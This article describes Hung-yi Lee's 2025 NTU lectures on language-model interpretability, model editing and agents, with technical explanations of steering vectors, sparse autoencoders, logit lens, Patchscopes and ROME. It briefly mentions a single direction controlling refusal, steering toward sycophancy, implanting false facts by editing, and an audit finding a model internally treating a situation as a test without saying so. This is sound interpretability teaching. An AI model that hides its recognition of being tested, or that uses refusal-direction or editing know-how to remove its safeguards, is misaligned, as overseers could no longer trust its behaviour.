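# Hung-yi Lee's 2025 lectures on language model interpretability, model editing and AI agents

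## The course, its audience and the concepts it assumes

Hung-yi Lee (李宏毅) is a professor of electrical engineering at National Taiwan University (NTU) who works on speech and natural language processing. Lee's homepage lists a master's degree (2010) and a doctorate (2012) from NTU, followed by research posts at Academia Sinica in Taipei and at MIT. Lee teaches machine learning in Mandarin and puts the recordings on YouTube.

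In spring 2025 Lee taught a course on large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which produce text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Three of its lectures cover mechanistic interpretability, model editing and AI agents. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of which internal parts of a trained model produce its behaviour, and model editing is changing one fact in a model. The material on agents covers how to make a language model work as a system that receives a goal and chooses its own successive actions. Early in the lectures on model internals and on agents, Lee warns the class that they will not train a model that day, but will examine or use one that is already trained.

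### The spring 2025 course

The official course page, National Taiwan University's *Machine Learning 2025 Spring* (2025), has a Friday schedule that runs from 21 February to the final exam week of 6 June. Lee lectured on ten of those Fridays. The others were holidays, exam weeks and a session by a guest team from the company Tomofun. He began with an overview of generative AI, then covered agents on 7 March and the inside of language models on 14 March. The students therefore studied how a trained model works before Lee explained where its abilities come from. The next lectures covered Mamba (a competitor of the Transformer, the design explained below), pretraining, fine-tuning and the forgetting it causes, and reasoning. Lee taught model editing on 2 May, followed by the merging of trained models and then speech.

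The course had ten homework assignments and a bonus competition. Students had four weeks for the first assignment and three for each of the others. Anyone can download Lee's slides from the course page as PowerPoint or PDF files.

The video titles are longer than the topic names on the course page. The series is called 生成式AI時代下的機器學習(2025), "Machine learning in the era of generative AI". funsung's blog post *生成式AI時代下的機器學習(2025)* (2025), published on 23 February, two days after the first class, links to the lecture video, so at least the first recording was online by then. Two sets of volunteer notes are the most convenient records of individual lectures. MLNLP-World's *MachineLearning2025Spring--Notes* (2025), on the code-sharing site GitHub, links to all twelve videos, and HackMD's *第10講:人工智慧的微創手術* (2025), on a site for shared notes, covers the model editing lecture.

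| Listed date | Topic on the course page | Title in the volunteer notes | Matching homework |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7 March | AI Agent | 一堂课搞懂AI Agent的原理 ("Understand how AI agents work in one class") | No. 2, due 28 March |
| 14 March | 剖析大型語言模型內部運作邏輯 ("Dissecting the internal logic of large language models") | 大型语言模型内部运作机制 ("Internal mechanisms of large language models") | No. 3, due 4 April |
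| 2 May | 模型編輯 ("Model editing") | 人工智慧的微創手術 — 淺談 Model Editing ("Minimally invasive surgery on AI: a brief look at model editing") | No. 8, due 30 May |

The last title comes from HackMD and the other two from MLNLP-World. The lecture on model internals is also called AI的腦科學, "the brain science of AI", but it is unconfirmed whether this is its exact YouTube title. The phrase does not appear on the course page, in Lee's slides or in MLNLP-World's list. Its absence from the list is only weak evidence against it, because MLNLP-World rewords titles. For example, it lists the editing lecture as 模型编辑 instead of 淺談 Model Editing.

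Model editing is the tenth video but belongs to the eighth lecture date, 2 May, because Lee used three sets of slides that day and each became a separate video. The other two videos cover how to evaluate a model's reasoning and how to shorten it.

### How a Transformer predicts the next token

In the 14 March slides for National Taiwan University, *大型語言模型內部運作機制* ("Internal mechanisms of large language models"), Lee assumes that the audience already knows the Transformer, the design behind most language models, and links to older recordings for anyone who does not. Lee gave a fuller explanation that autumn in *一堂課看懂語言模型內部運作* ("Understand the inner workings of language models in one class"), using the phrase 兩顆青蘋果 ("two green apples") as the worked example.

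The model first splits the text into tokens, the units it processes and predicts. Lee simplifies by treating every character as one token, so the phrase has five: 兩, 顆, 青, 蘋 and 果. The model looks up each token in a table to get a list of numbers, the token's first activation vector. At this stage 果 has the same vector in every text. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each with an attention part and a feed-forward part.

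Attention brings in the context. To update 果, the model multiplies its vector by a learned matrix, which gives a "query". A second matrix turns the vector of every token into a "key". The dot product of the query with each key is a score for how much that token matters to 果. In Lee's illustration the scores are 0 for 兩, −0.5 for 顆, 2.5 for 青, 3 for 蘋 and 1 for 果 itself. A function called softmax turns scores into positive weights that sum to 1:

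wᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

Here the weights are 0.03, 0.02, 0.33, 0.55 and 0.07. A third matrix gives each token a "value" vector, and the model adds up these vectors in proportion to the weights. The resulting vector for 果 comes mostly from 蘋, the other half of the word for apple, and 青, "green". The model runs several such "heads" in parallel. In Lee's example, a second head detects quantities and gives 兩, "two", a weight of 0.80. In practice, the weighted sum for a token includes only that token and the ones before it.

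The feed-forward part handles each token separately. It consists of neurons, and each neuron computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the vector, adds a constant, and outputs the result if it is positive and zero if it is not:

y = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

That output is the neuron's activation.

Each part adds its output to the vector it works on instead of overwriting it, and this running sum is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model compares the vector of the final token, 果, with a vector for every token in the vocabulary to get one score per token. Softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The software then picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

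Every layer only adds something to the residual stream, so a researcher can read the sum at a middle layer or push it in some direction by adding another vector. Much of the lecture on model internals depends on one of these two techniques.

### Evidence of the audience

Lee's YouTube channel had 48,000 subscribers and more than four million views in October 2019, according to an old homepage at National Taiwan University. The biography in NTU AI-CoRE's *Principal Investigator*, a staff page of the university's AI research centre, gives more than 350,000 subscribers. The staff page is undated but mentions awards from 2026, so the subscriber count grew about sevenfold in six or seven years at most. The channel has many courses, so these figures don't measure the audience for the three lectures, and no reliable, dated view count is available for them.

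Kuan-Yi (Gary) Lee, presumably the 李冠儀 among the course's teaching assistants, reports building an automatic grading pipeline for more than 750 students in spring 2025 and running a grading system for more than 1,100 that autumn. National Taipei University of Technology's course description, *生成式人工智慧與機器學習導論*, lists 2,080 planned places for the autumn course: 1,000 for NTU and 20 for each partner university, which implies 54 partners. That capacity was set before term, and Kuan-Yi Lee's figure is probably closer to the number of students who handed in work.

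The course is available on Bilibili, the Chinese video site, as BV1aiADewEBC, which MLNLP-World lists alongside Lee's own page and channel. No dated view count is available for this upload either, though it would be the best single clue to the audience in mainland China. On the old homepage, Lee wrote that "someone" had put recordings on Bilibili for people who could not connect to YouTube, and linked to two uploads. Lee therefore seems to have tolerated the early reposts, but those were of older courses, and nothing comparable is known for 2025. It is unclear whether Lee authorised any of these uploads.

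Volunteers have written up the lectures at some length. The HackMD notes on model editing are dated 11 May 2025, nine days after the class, and follow the slides almost one by one. MLNLP-World put its collection, which has a single contributor, on GitHub on 22 September 2025, after a summer of study. A month later, on 22 October, it had 18 stars (GitHub's bookmarks) and no other users had copied it. That is far below the 350,000 subscribers, although few people who watch a lecture look for someone else's notes on GitHub. The agent lecture has also become an article, Data Thinking Notes' *Understanding AI Agents*, which retells what it calls Lee's "popular" video and has an estimated reading time of 67 minutes.

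The self-study guide csdiy.wiki also recommends Lee's course in its *National Taiwan University* entry, citing its humour (Pokémon appear in the slides) and breadth, and estimates 80 hours of work. The entry describes 15 assignments, which fits the 2023 edition, but a note adds that the 2025 version differs greatly from its predecessors and concentrates on language models and agents.

Reuse by other teachers is the most telling evidence, because a lecturer who borrows slides has at least judged them good enough to teach from. Two later agent lectures closely resemble Lee's. One is Sun's *AI Agents*, taught at the University of Toronto, which has "Credits to Hung-yi Lee" on its opening slide. It is largely an English translation of Lee's lecture, with some cuts and a joke about how to translate "AI agent" into Chinese. Lee demonstrates tool use with a question about the temperature in Kaohsiung,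 a city in southern Taiwan, at 2 p.m. on 10 March 2025. The same example appears in the autumn 2025 agent slides from National Taiwan University. Sun changed the city to Toronto, but on several slides the model still looks up the temperature in Kaohsiung, which would reveal the source even without the credit.

Ye Wang (王烨), a researcher at an optics institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences in Changchun, gave the other lecture, *AI Agent 核心技术与前沿探索* ("Core technologies and frontiers of AI agents"), in April 2026. The text of the slides cites 18 papers and does not credit Lee. Yet for long stretches the lecture follows Lee's order of topics: the Go program AlphaGo, whether language models can play chess, the first wave of agents in 2023, a village of simulated people, agents in the game Minecraft, and then memory, tools and planning. It also includes the temperature question, with Changchun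 in place of Kaohsiung.

The shared wording is stronger evidence that Wang drew on Lee's lecture than the shared examples are, since anyone who teaches this subject might choose AlphaGo. Lee heads one slide "AI Agent 不是最近才熱門" (agents did not become popular only recently) and adds that they went viral once in the spring of 2023. Wang has both lines in the same words, converted to simplified characters. Sun's translation cannot have been Wang's only source, because Wang also covers StreamBench, a test of whether agents improve with experience, which Sun leaves out. Much of Wang's lecture probably derives from Lee's, directly or through someone else's copy. Wang may have acknowledged this aloud in class. Wang also added a good deal, including newer agents such as OpenClaw, a slide on security risks and an agent for optical design.

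Even complete figures would not show how many people watched the lectures or understood them. A student who plays the agent lecture three times can add three views, while a study group watching on one screen adds one. Subscribers may never have opened these particular videos, and someone can copy a formula carefully into their notes without understanding it. Homework marks would be better evidence of understanding, but they would cover only the enrolled students, who had assistants and deadlines, and not the much larger public that watches alone.

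### Where the topics went next

Lee returned to two of the three topics within half a year. The autumn 2025 course was an introduction for beginners, open to students at the partner universities and taught mostly by livestream, with recordings due online the following Monday. The schedule from National Taiwan University (2025) lists ten lectures. The second, on 19 September, covered agents and "context engineering", which means choosing what text a model gets to see. The third, on 26 September, returned to the model's internal workings. In this lecture, the one with the green apples, Lee repeats several demonstrations from the spring, recommends the spring recording as further viewing, and ends with code that students can run.

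National Taiwan University's *Machine Learning 2026 Spring* (2026) moved agents to the start of the course, covering them on the first two dates, 6 and 13 March. Lee opened with *解剖小龍蝦* ("Dissecting the little lobster"), which explains agents by examining how OpenClaw, a program that lets a language model act on a computer, works. Its example is an agent that creates a YouTube channel, draws its own profile picture and produces a video for the channel. One slide lists Lee's earlier agent lectures, from 2023 through autumn 2025, to show that the idea was not new. Later in the term, Lee asked whether AI can improve itself. The slides for the second part of that topic, *人工智慧能否自我成長 (下集)*, define an agent as a language model plus a "harness", the software around it. They also describe training loops in which one part proposes problems, another solves them and a third checks the answers, with almost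 no human involvement.

The other two topics changed more. Two classes in March 2026 still had "inside the model" in their titles, but they covered the engineering of faster text generation and of handling very long inputs. Model editing no longer had a lecture and remained only as homework 6, which students received on 24 April and had to finish by 14 May.

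## Finding out what happens inside a language model

Lee's lecture of 14 March 2025 starts with a single neuron, then covers a layer and groups of neurons, and ends with ways to have the model describe its internal state in words. Lee had covered some of this material in a 2024 lecture, 大型語言模型在「想」什麼呢？ ("What are large language models thinking?"). One of the main tools in that lecture was probing, in which a researcher trains a small classifier to predict a property of a word, such as its part of speech, from the word's activation vector at some layer. If the classifier succeeds, the vector probably contains that information, but the model may not use it. Many of the 2025 methods go further by changing something inside the model and checking whether the output changes too.

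### One neuron

Lee's example is a neuron that might make a model swear. Suppose the model swears whenever the neuron fires, meaning its activation is high. Lee points out that this shows only a correlation. The neuron might respond to an angry message from the user while other parts of the model produce the swearing. The next test is to remove the neuron and see whether the model can still swear. The obvious way to remove it is to set its activation to 0, but Lee's slide has a question mark after the zero. A neuron may rarely be at zero in normal use, so forcing it there could disturb the model in other ways. Lee adds an optional test of whether stronger activation produces stronger swear words.

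Some neurons do seem to have one clear function. Lee shows neurons that track grammatical number and a well-known "Trump neuron" in a model that handles images and text. In the 2023 slides *用 AI 來解釋 AI* ("Using AI to explain AI"), Lee had relied on correlation alone, calling a neuron a "correct neuron" if it output large values whenever the model read "right" or "correct". OpenAI had its model GPT-4 propose explanations for neurons with messier behaviour in the older GPT-2.

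The 2025 lecture is more pessimistic because many neurons may share one task, and one neuron may take part in many tasks. Lee explains why a model might work this way by counting possible tasks and patterns. If every neuron had its own task, a layer of 4,096 neurons (Lee's figure for Meta's Llama 3 8B) could perform 4,096 tasks. If combinations of neurons have tasks, there are 2^4096 possible patterns, a number with 1,234 digits, even when each neuron can only be on or off. In Lee's illustration, neurons 123, 643 and 3987 form one combination and neurons 11, 123 and 777 form another, so looking at neuron 123 alone would be confusing. The count doesn't show that trained models use this capacity.

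Evidence from late 2026 suggests that language models mix several jobs in one neuron less than researchers had thought. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata examined the open model Qwen3-32B. Neurons in such models can have negative as well as positive activations, and Cammarata treats the two signs as separate "poles". Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. Much of the apparent mixing comes from neurons whose job grew during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

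Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and says the percentages depend on what counts as one job. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity*, a paper at the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, explains why the definition matters. Researchers use several criteria for a unit with a single meaning, including that it fires on similar inputs or that it plays one causal role, and a unit can meet one criterion without meeting another. Chris Potts of Stanford called the essay little more than a hunch, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review.

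In a more rigorous follow-up, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) switched off the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations they studied in another Qwen model, and its prediction error rose by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents write short descriptions of neurons. Given only a neuron's description, a second model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy.

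inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the switching-off test on 23 open models, with the same 2.9% limit. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number. In Google's Gemma 3 family the number rose from about 14,000 per token in the smallest model to about 286,000 in the largest. Even if every one of those neurons has a clear description, nobody can explain a token by reading 286,000 of them.

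In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at both what makes a neuron fire and what it adds to the residual stream. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds "John" for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, so its contribution is the same even though its inputs look unrelated. In their samples, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of cases or fewer. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. These findings support Lee's claim that many neurons share one task, but make his claim that one neuron does many unrelated things look much weaker.

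### One layer: function vectors

Lee suggests looking for a direction in activation space that produces a behaviour, instead of reading neurons one by one. Lee calls this direction a function vector, although some papers use the term only when the prompt demonstrates a task through examples.

Take sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. Lee's method assumes that the activation vector at some layer of a sycophantic reply is a sycophancy component plus everything else the text involves. A researcher averages the vectors from many sycophantic cases, does the same for cases without sycophancy, and subtracts. If the two sets of texts are otherwise similar, "everything else" roughly cancels. With three made-up numbers per vector instead of thousands, the averages might be (2, 1, 3) with the behaviour and (1, 1, 1) without it:

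v = (2, 1, 3) − (1, 1, 1) = (1, 0, 2)

The middle number is the same in both averages, so it drops out. The choice of texts matters a lot, because if all the sycophantic replies were about poetry and all the others about tax, v would represent poetry as well as sycophancy.

To test v, the researcher takes a new input that would normally get a frank reply, adds v to the residual stream at the same layer, and sees whether the reply becomes flattering. Subtracting v should make a flattering model more frank. In the autumn 2025 slides, Lee explains that one can choose the layer by extracting a vector at every layer and seeing which one works.

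Lee's main example is refusal. Published research found that a single direction largely controls whether a chat model declines a request. Lee also shows vectors for truthfulness.

Adding v tests causation, but it does not prove that v represents only "sycophancy". In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained one vector that produces four different behaviours depending on how strongly one adds it, and two vectors that each produce their own behaviour but whose sum produces an unrelated third. One objection is that Hewitt found these vectors by optimisation, which can exploit oddities that a difference of averages would never encounter. Hewitt replies that averages of activations are odd too, and that nobody has a good definition of a "natural" vector. The experiments are a good reason to test Lee's kind of vector at several strengths and in combination with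 others, though they do not show that it has the same problems.

Function vectors are also closely linked to neurons. A feed-forward neuron adds its activation times one fixed vector to the residual stream, so each neuron already has a direction. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap used these directions to steer open models and found that they worked about as well as trained steering methods.

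### Finding all the directions: sparse autoencoders

The averaging method finds only the behaviours that a researcher thinks to look for. Lee next asks whether one can find all the function vectors of a layer at once. Suppose there are K of them, v₁ to v_K. Each activation vector h should then be a sum of a few of them plus a small error e. In Lee's example, the vector for one text is

h = 0.1v₁₀₁ + 0.2v₄₁₀ + 0.1v₄₁₁ + 0.6v₁₃₉₉ + e

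and the vector for another text uses v₁₁, v₃₀ and, again, v₄₁₀. Chang, in *Interpretability*, a University of Massachusetts lecture that takes its structure and some slides from Lee's, introduces the idea through clustering. A clustering program would have to put "Trump speaks" either with sentences about Trump or with sentences about speaking, whereas this method can describe it as part of each.

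Nobody knows the directions or the coefficients α in advance. Lee finds both by minimising one quantity over N activation vectors:

L = Σₙ ‖eⁿ‖² + λ Σₙ Σₖ αₖⁿ

The first term is the squared error, and the second is the sum of all the coefficients, weighted by λ. A sparse autoencoder is a network that solves this problem approximately. One part computes the coefficients from h, and another rebuilds h from the coefficients and the directions.

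Lee shows why the second term is necessary with two data points, (0.1, 0.2, 0.3) and (0.5, 0.4, 0.3). The three coordinate axes, (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), rebuild both perfectly, with the original numbers as coefficients. The same trick works for any data, so a perfect fit alone reveals nothing about the model. Directions of length 1 that point straight at the two data points also fit perfectly, but they need only one coefficient each, √0.14 ≈ 0.37 and √0.5 ≈ 0.71:

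| Directions | Coefficients for the first point | Coefficients for the second point | Squared error | Sum of coefficients |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three coordinate axes | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 | 0.5, 0.4, 0.3 | 0 | 1.8 |
| Unit vectors along the data points | 0.37, 0 | 0, 0.71 | 0 | about 1.08 |

For any positive λ, the data directions give a lower loss than the axes. This comparison is fair only because all the directions have length 1. If the axes could be ten times longer, their coefficients would be ten times smaller and sum to 0.18, and the fit would still be perfect. Even longer directions could bring the penalty arbitrarily close to zero. Lee's formula omits both the length condition and the condition that coefficients cannot be negative.

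Templeton, Conerly and colleagues deal with both points in *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), the Anthropic paper behind this part of the lecture. They multiply each coefficient in the penalty by the length of its direction, so stretching a direction to shrink its coefficient doesn't lower the penalty, and their network sets negative coefficients to zero. They trained three autoencoders on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million directions, which they call features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token.

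Lee shows several of these features. Feature 31164353 responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in both text and images, even though the autoencoder was trained only on text. Feature 847723 is a "sycophantic praise" feature, according to a quotation in Willison's blog post on the paper, so the autoencoder found without guidance the kind of direction that researchers have to look for deliberately with the averaging method. Feature 1013764, which gets three slides, appears to be the paper's feature for errors in computer code. Another slide, on the rare metal terbium, probably illustrates the finding that rarer concepts get their own features only in larger autoencoders.

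Templeton and colleagues were open about the gaps. The autoencoders explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, which could leave up to a third unexplained, and 65% of the features in the largest one never fired in a sample of 10 million tokens. Later work found deeper problems. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) lists several:

- When researchers trained the same autoencoder again from a different random start, only about 30% of the features reappeared.
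- Autoencoders with random features matched trained ones on several standard tests.
- Plain logistic regression, a much simpler method, was better at detecting concepts in activation vectors.

The instability is serious for Lee's question, because if the features change from run to run, they can hardly be *the* function vectors of the layer. Two papers disagree to some extent about how bad it is. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) reports that the features that reappear carry most of the useful signal, and that the others at least fall in the same region of activation space each time. By contrast, *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that in five models the 50 most important features reappeared only 5–11% of the time, compared with 47–63% for all features. The cause was a single direction with enormous activations, which each training run divided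 up differently. All five were models in which such a direction dominates, which may explain much of the conflict between the papers. In such models, though, the features a researcher would look at first are the least trustworthy.

Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) warn in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that probing and some causal tests, too, can produce plausible explanations of a network with random weights, which has learned nothing. The title refers to a 2009 study in which a standard analysis of brain scans found signs of social emotion in a dead salmon. A sensible control is therefore to run the same analysis on an untrained network.

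Neurons have become a serious alternative to autoencoder features. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that feed-forward neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as autoencoder features do, with no second network to train. Two leading teams have also changed their goals. The Google DeepMind team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to more practical problems. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a similar shift at Anthropic, from breaking the whole network into parts to safety work aimed at results within 18 months.

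### Groups of neurons: a model of the model

A list of directions does not explain how a model gets from a question to an answer, so Lee proposes building a "model of the language model", just as a language model is a model of human language. It must be simpler than the original but faithful, meaning that it keeps the original's important features.

The worked example is factual recall. Given "The Taipei 101 is located in", a language model continues with "Taipei". Let x be the activation vector for "Taipei 101" at some middle layer, and y the vector at the end from which the model predicts the next token. Many layers of attention and neurons lie between them. The simple model replaces them all with one linear function:

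y = Wx + b

The matrix W and the vector b belong to the relation "is located in" and should work for any landmark. One can test this by computing Wx′ + b with the same W and b, where x′ is the vector for the Space Needle, and checking whether the result gives "Seattle". Each relation has its own W and b. With those for "has a height of", the vector for Taipei 101 should give 508, its height in metres.

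Lee also describes a stricter test, which uses the simple model to predict the effect of a change in the real one. Suppose we want the answer "Kaohsiung". The equation gives the change Δx that this requires:

W(x + Δx) + b = y_Kaohsiung, so WΔx = y_Kaohsiung − y_Taipei

The researcher then adds Δx to the vector inside the real language model. If the model now answers "Kaohsiung", the linear function has captured something the model uses.

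*Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, the 2023 paper that Lee draws on here, measures faithfulness by how often the linear function and the full model pick the same token. They mostly agree for some relations, but for many others the model answers correctly and the linear function does not, so recall in those cases must involve something more complicated. The linear function's success with Taipei 101 and the Space Needle therefore does not mean it will work for other relations.

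Lee then turns briefly to circuits, which are more general. A circuit is a small subset of a model's parts and connections that reproduces one behaviour by itself. A program can find one automatically by removing connections in turn and keeping those whose removal changes the behaviour. A faster variant estimates the effect of each removal instead of testing it. The best-known example, in GPT-2 small, completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Lee also cites work on how Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, answers multiple-choice questions, and work on circuits whose parts are sparse autoencoder features. These features are unstable, which makes the circuits built from them unstable too. Avoiding this problem is one attraction of the neuron circuits that Arora and colleagues trace.

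### Letting the model state its thoughts

The simplest way to find out what happens inside a language model is to ask it. Lee recommended this in 2024, half in jest, and then warned that the model's answers may not be reliable. They also cannot show at which layer the model worked something out. Models have since become better at reasoning without writing down the steps. Lindsey reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much more capable of this than earlier Claude models. Methods that directly read the activations are therefore more important now.

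The logit lens takes the last step of a prediction, which scores every token in the vocabulary, and also applies it to the vectors from earlier layers. This gives the tokens the model would have predicted if it had stopped at each layer. Lee's slides credit an early version of the idea to work with Wei-Tsung Kao and Tsung-Han Wu.

Lee takes one example from *Do Llamas Work in English?*, a paper about Meta's Llama 2. When prompted to translate the French word "fleur" into Chinese, the model correctly outputs 花. In the middle layers, however, the logit lens shows the English word "flower", and the Chinese character replaces it only near the end. Llama 2 may be processing the word in English, but the lens can only express a vector as tokens from the vocabulary. It would also show "flower" if the middle layers held a language-neutral idea of a flower that happened to lie closest to the English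 word.

Lee also notes that the logit lens gives only one token at a time, and that this token predicts what comes next rather than describing what the vector contains. Patchscopes avoids both limits. A researcher takes an activation vector from one text, inserts it at a chosen position in a second prompt, and lets the model continue. Lee uses the vector for 李宏毅老師 ("Teacher Hung-yi Lee"). The second prompt is a list: Leonardo, American actor; TSMC, Taiwanese company; X. When Lee gave this prompt to ChatGPT as ordinary text, it treated X as the website and continued with "American social media platform". When the vector replaces X, the continuation shown on the slide is "professor at National Taiwan University".

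Lee warns that the examples may have shaped this apparently successful answer. Both pair a nationality with a kind of occupation or business, and one mentions Taiwan. When the second prompt asks for a secret about X instead, the answer on the slide is that he is a 肥宅, roughly a fat nerd. Asking for a secret presumes there is one, so the model may be making one up. In the autumn version, Lee replaces the examples with a plain "please briefly introduce [X]". That removes one source of bias, although any prompt influences the answer somewhat.

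A later method from Anthropic includes a check that Patchscopes lacks. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of a model to describe an activation vector in words and another to rebuild the vector from the description alone. A description that only reflected the prompt would make the vector hard to rebuild. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the method found cases where the model's activations represented the situation as a test but its output did not mention this. Because the training rewards accurate rebuilding rather than truthful descriptions, the team checked its main findings with other methods.

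### The homework

*GenAI-ML HW3*, by the teaching assistants 蔡, 上官 and 標 (2025), is the autumn 2025 version of the homework on this lecture. It has ten multiple-choice questions on the logit lens, function vectors and Patchscopes. Students run the supplied sample code for the first two methods on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which is small enough for a free online notebook. Only two of the questions involve the code.

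Students could retake the quiz as often as they liked before the deadline of 17 October, and only their best score counted, so a high mark is weak evidence of understanding. People outside the course can also see the questions, but not the answers. The reading list links to the spring video under the title 第三講：AI 的腦科學 — 語言模型內部運作機制剖析 ("Lecture 3: The brain science of AI: dissecting the internal mechanisms of language models"), so "the brain science of AI" appears to be part of the lecture's YouTube title.

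## Changing one fact in a trained model

In the lecture on model editing, Lee tries to teach a trained model a single new fact, that the most handsome person in the world is Hung-yi Lee. The slides, National Taiwan University's *Model Editing* (2025), contrast this with ordinary post-training, which teaches broader skills such as a new language or tool use. A more practical edit would replace the name of the US president after an election.

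One could try fine-tuning, which means continuing the model's training, here on one question and the answer "Hung-yi Lee". But the model can fit this single example perfectly by learning to give that answer either to this question or to every question. On Lee's slide, the fine-tuned model outputs that Hung-yi Lee is also the president of the United States.

### What a good edit has to do

Lee's questions cover both what an edit should change and what it should leave alone:

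| Test | Lee's question | Desired answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reliability | Who is the most handsome person in the world? | Hung-yi Lee |
| Generalization: paraphrase | The same question in a different word order | Hung-yi Lee |
| Generalization: reversal | Who is Hung-yi Lee? | The most handsome person in the world |
| Generalization: portability | Where does the most handsome person in the world work? | National Taiwan University |
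| Locality | Who is the US president? | Trump, as before |

According to HackMD's notes, papers differ in how much they count as generalization, and portability is the hardest part. Locality is harder to preserve for questions close to the edited one. An edit is more likely to change the answer to "Who is the tallest person in the world?", which is much closer to the edited question, than the answer to a question about the president. *Towards Reliable, Generalizable, and Specific In-Context Knowledge Editing via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines locality, which it calls specificity, as agreement with the unedited model. By that definition, the answer to an unrelated question should stay the same even if it is wrong.

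Lee sorts the methods by whether they change the model's parameters and, if so, whether a person or another network works out the change.

### Putting the fact in the prompt

In-context knowledge editing (IKE) states the new fact in the prompt without changing the model's parameters. Lee demonstrates it on GPT-4o with retrieval switched off. According to the HackMD notes, a model may not accept a new fact just because the prompt contains it, a problem that also arises with agents that search the web. Lee therefore also gives the model examples of how to use new information.

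Zheng, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Can We Edit Factual Knowledge by In-Context Learning?*, used three kinds of example, each containing a new fact, a question and an answer. "Copy" examples repeat the fact, "update" examples ask about it in other words, and "retain" examples ask about something else and keep the original answer. For each edit, their program picks 32 examples similar to the new fact and puts the most similar ones last, nearest the question.

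IKE was tested on CounterFact, a dataset of deliberately false statements. With only the new fact in the prompt, the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J ranked the new answer above the old one 99.7% of the time, but it kept the right answer for similar subjects in only 37.9% of cases. Adding IKE's examples to the prompt mainly improved this second figure, which measures locality, raising it to 77.0% in GPT-J and from 32.3% to 85.1% in the much larger OPT-175B.

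The drawback is that the prompt has to accompany every question. *Persuasion Tokens for Editing Factual Knowledge in LLMs* (2026) proposes a much shorter replacement meant to have the same effect.

### Rewriting one matrix: ROME

Rank-One Model Editing, or ROME, changes the parameters directly. On a slide, Lee compares it to the 思想鋼印, the "mental seal" that implants beliefs in Liu Cixin's *Three-Body* novels. In his example, the edit makes the model answer that the Space Needle is in Taipei instead of Seattle. The method is to find the part of the network most involved in the answer and then change the parameters there.

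The search method, causal tracing, comes from Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. It runs the model three times:

1. The model reads "The Space Needle is in" normally, and the researcher saves every activation vector.
2. The researcher adds random noise to the initial vectors for "The Space Needle". The model can no longer tell which landmark it is, and the probability of "Seattle" collapses. It falls from 0.923 to 0.001 in an example from Hase, Bansal and colleagues' *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023).
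3. The researcher repeats the noisy run but puts back one saved vector, at one token and one layer. If "Seattle" recovers, that vector carried information about the answer.

Meng and colleagues did this for 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single vector at layer 15, on the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. At that token, restoring feed-forward outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6. Lee guesses, according to HackMD's notes, that the middle layers hold the fact and attention later carries it to the end of the sentence.

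A feed-forward layer has two matrices. The first, followed by the activation function, turns a token's vector into a list of neuron activations, k. The second, W, turns k into the output v = Wk, which the layer adds to the residual stream. One can think of k as a key and v as the value stored under it. Geva and colleagues proposed this view in 2021, treating each neuron as a separate key. Dai and colleagues then looked for "knowledge neurons" tied to particular facts and edited their weights. Meng and colleagues instead treat all of W as one memory in which many facts share the same weights. In their CounterFact test on GPT-2 XL, the knowledge-neuron method made the new answer more probable than the old one in 28.7% of cases, only slightly more than the 22.2% with no edit.

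To edit a fact, ROME computes a key k\* for "Space Needle" and a value v\* that makes the model answer "Taipei". For k\*, it averages the neuron activations at the last token of the name across multiple texts. It finds v\* by gradient descent, adjusting the layer's output until the model gives the new answer. A second term in this search keeps the model's continuations of "Space Needle is a" close to the originals, so that the edit doesn't change what kind of thing the model describes the Space Needle as.

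What remains is to find a new matrix Ŵ that stores v\* under k\* and disturbs the other keys K and their values V as little as possible:

minimise ‖ŴK − V‖² subject to Ŵk\* = v\*

This has an exact solution:

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

Here v\* − Wk\* is the desired output minus the current output. The matrix C = KKᵀ describes which directions are common among other keys, and ROME estimates it from Wikipedia text. The change to W is called "rank-one" because it is a column of numbers times a row of numbers.

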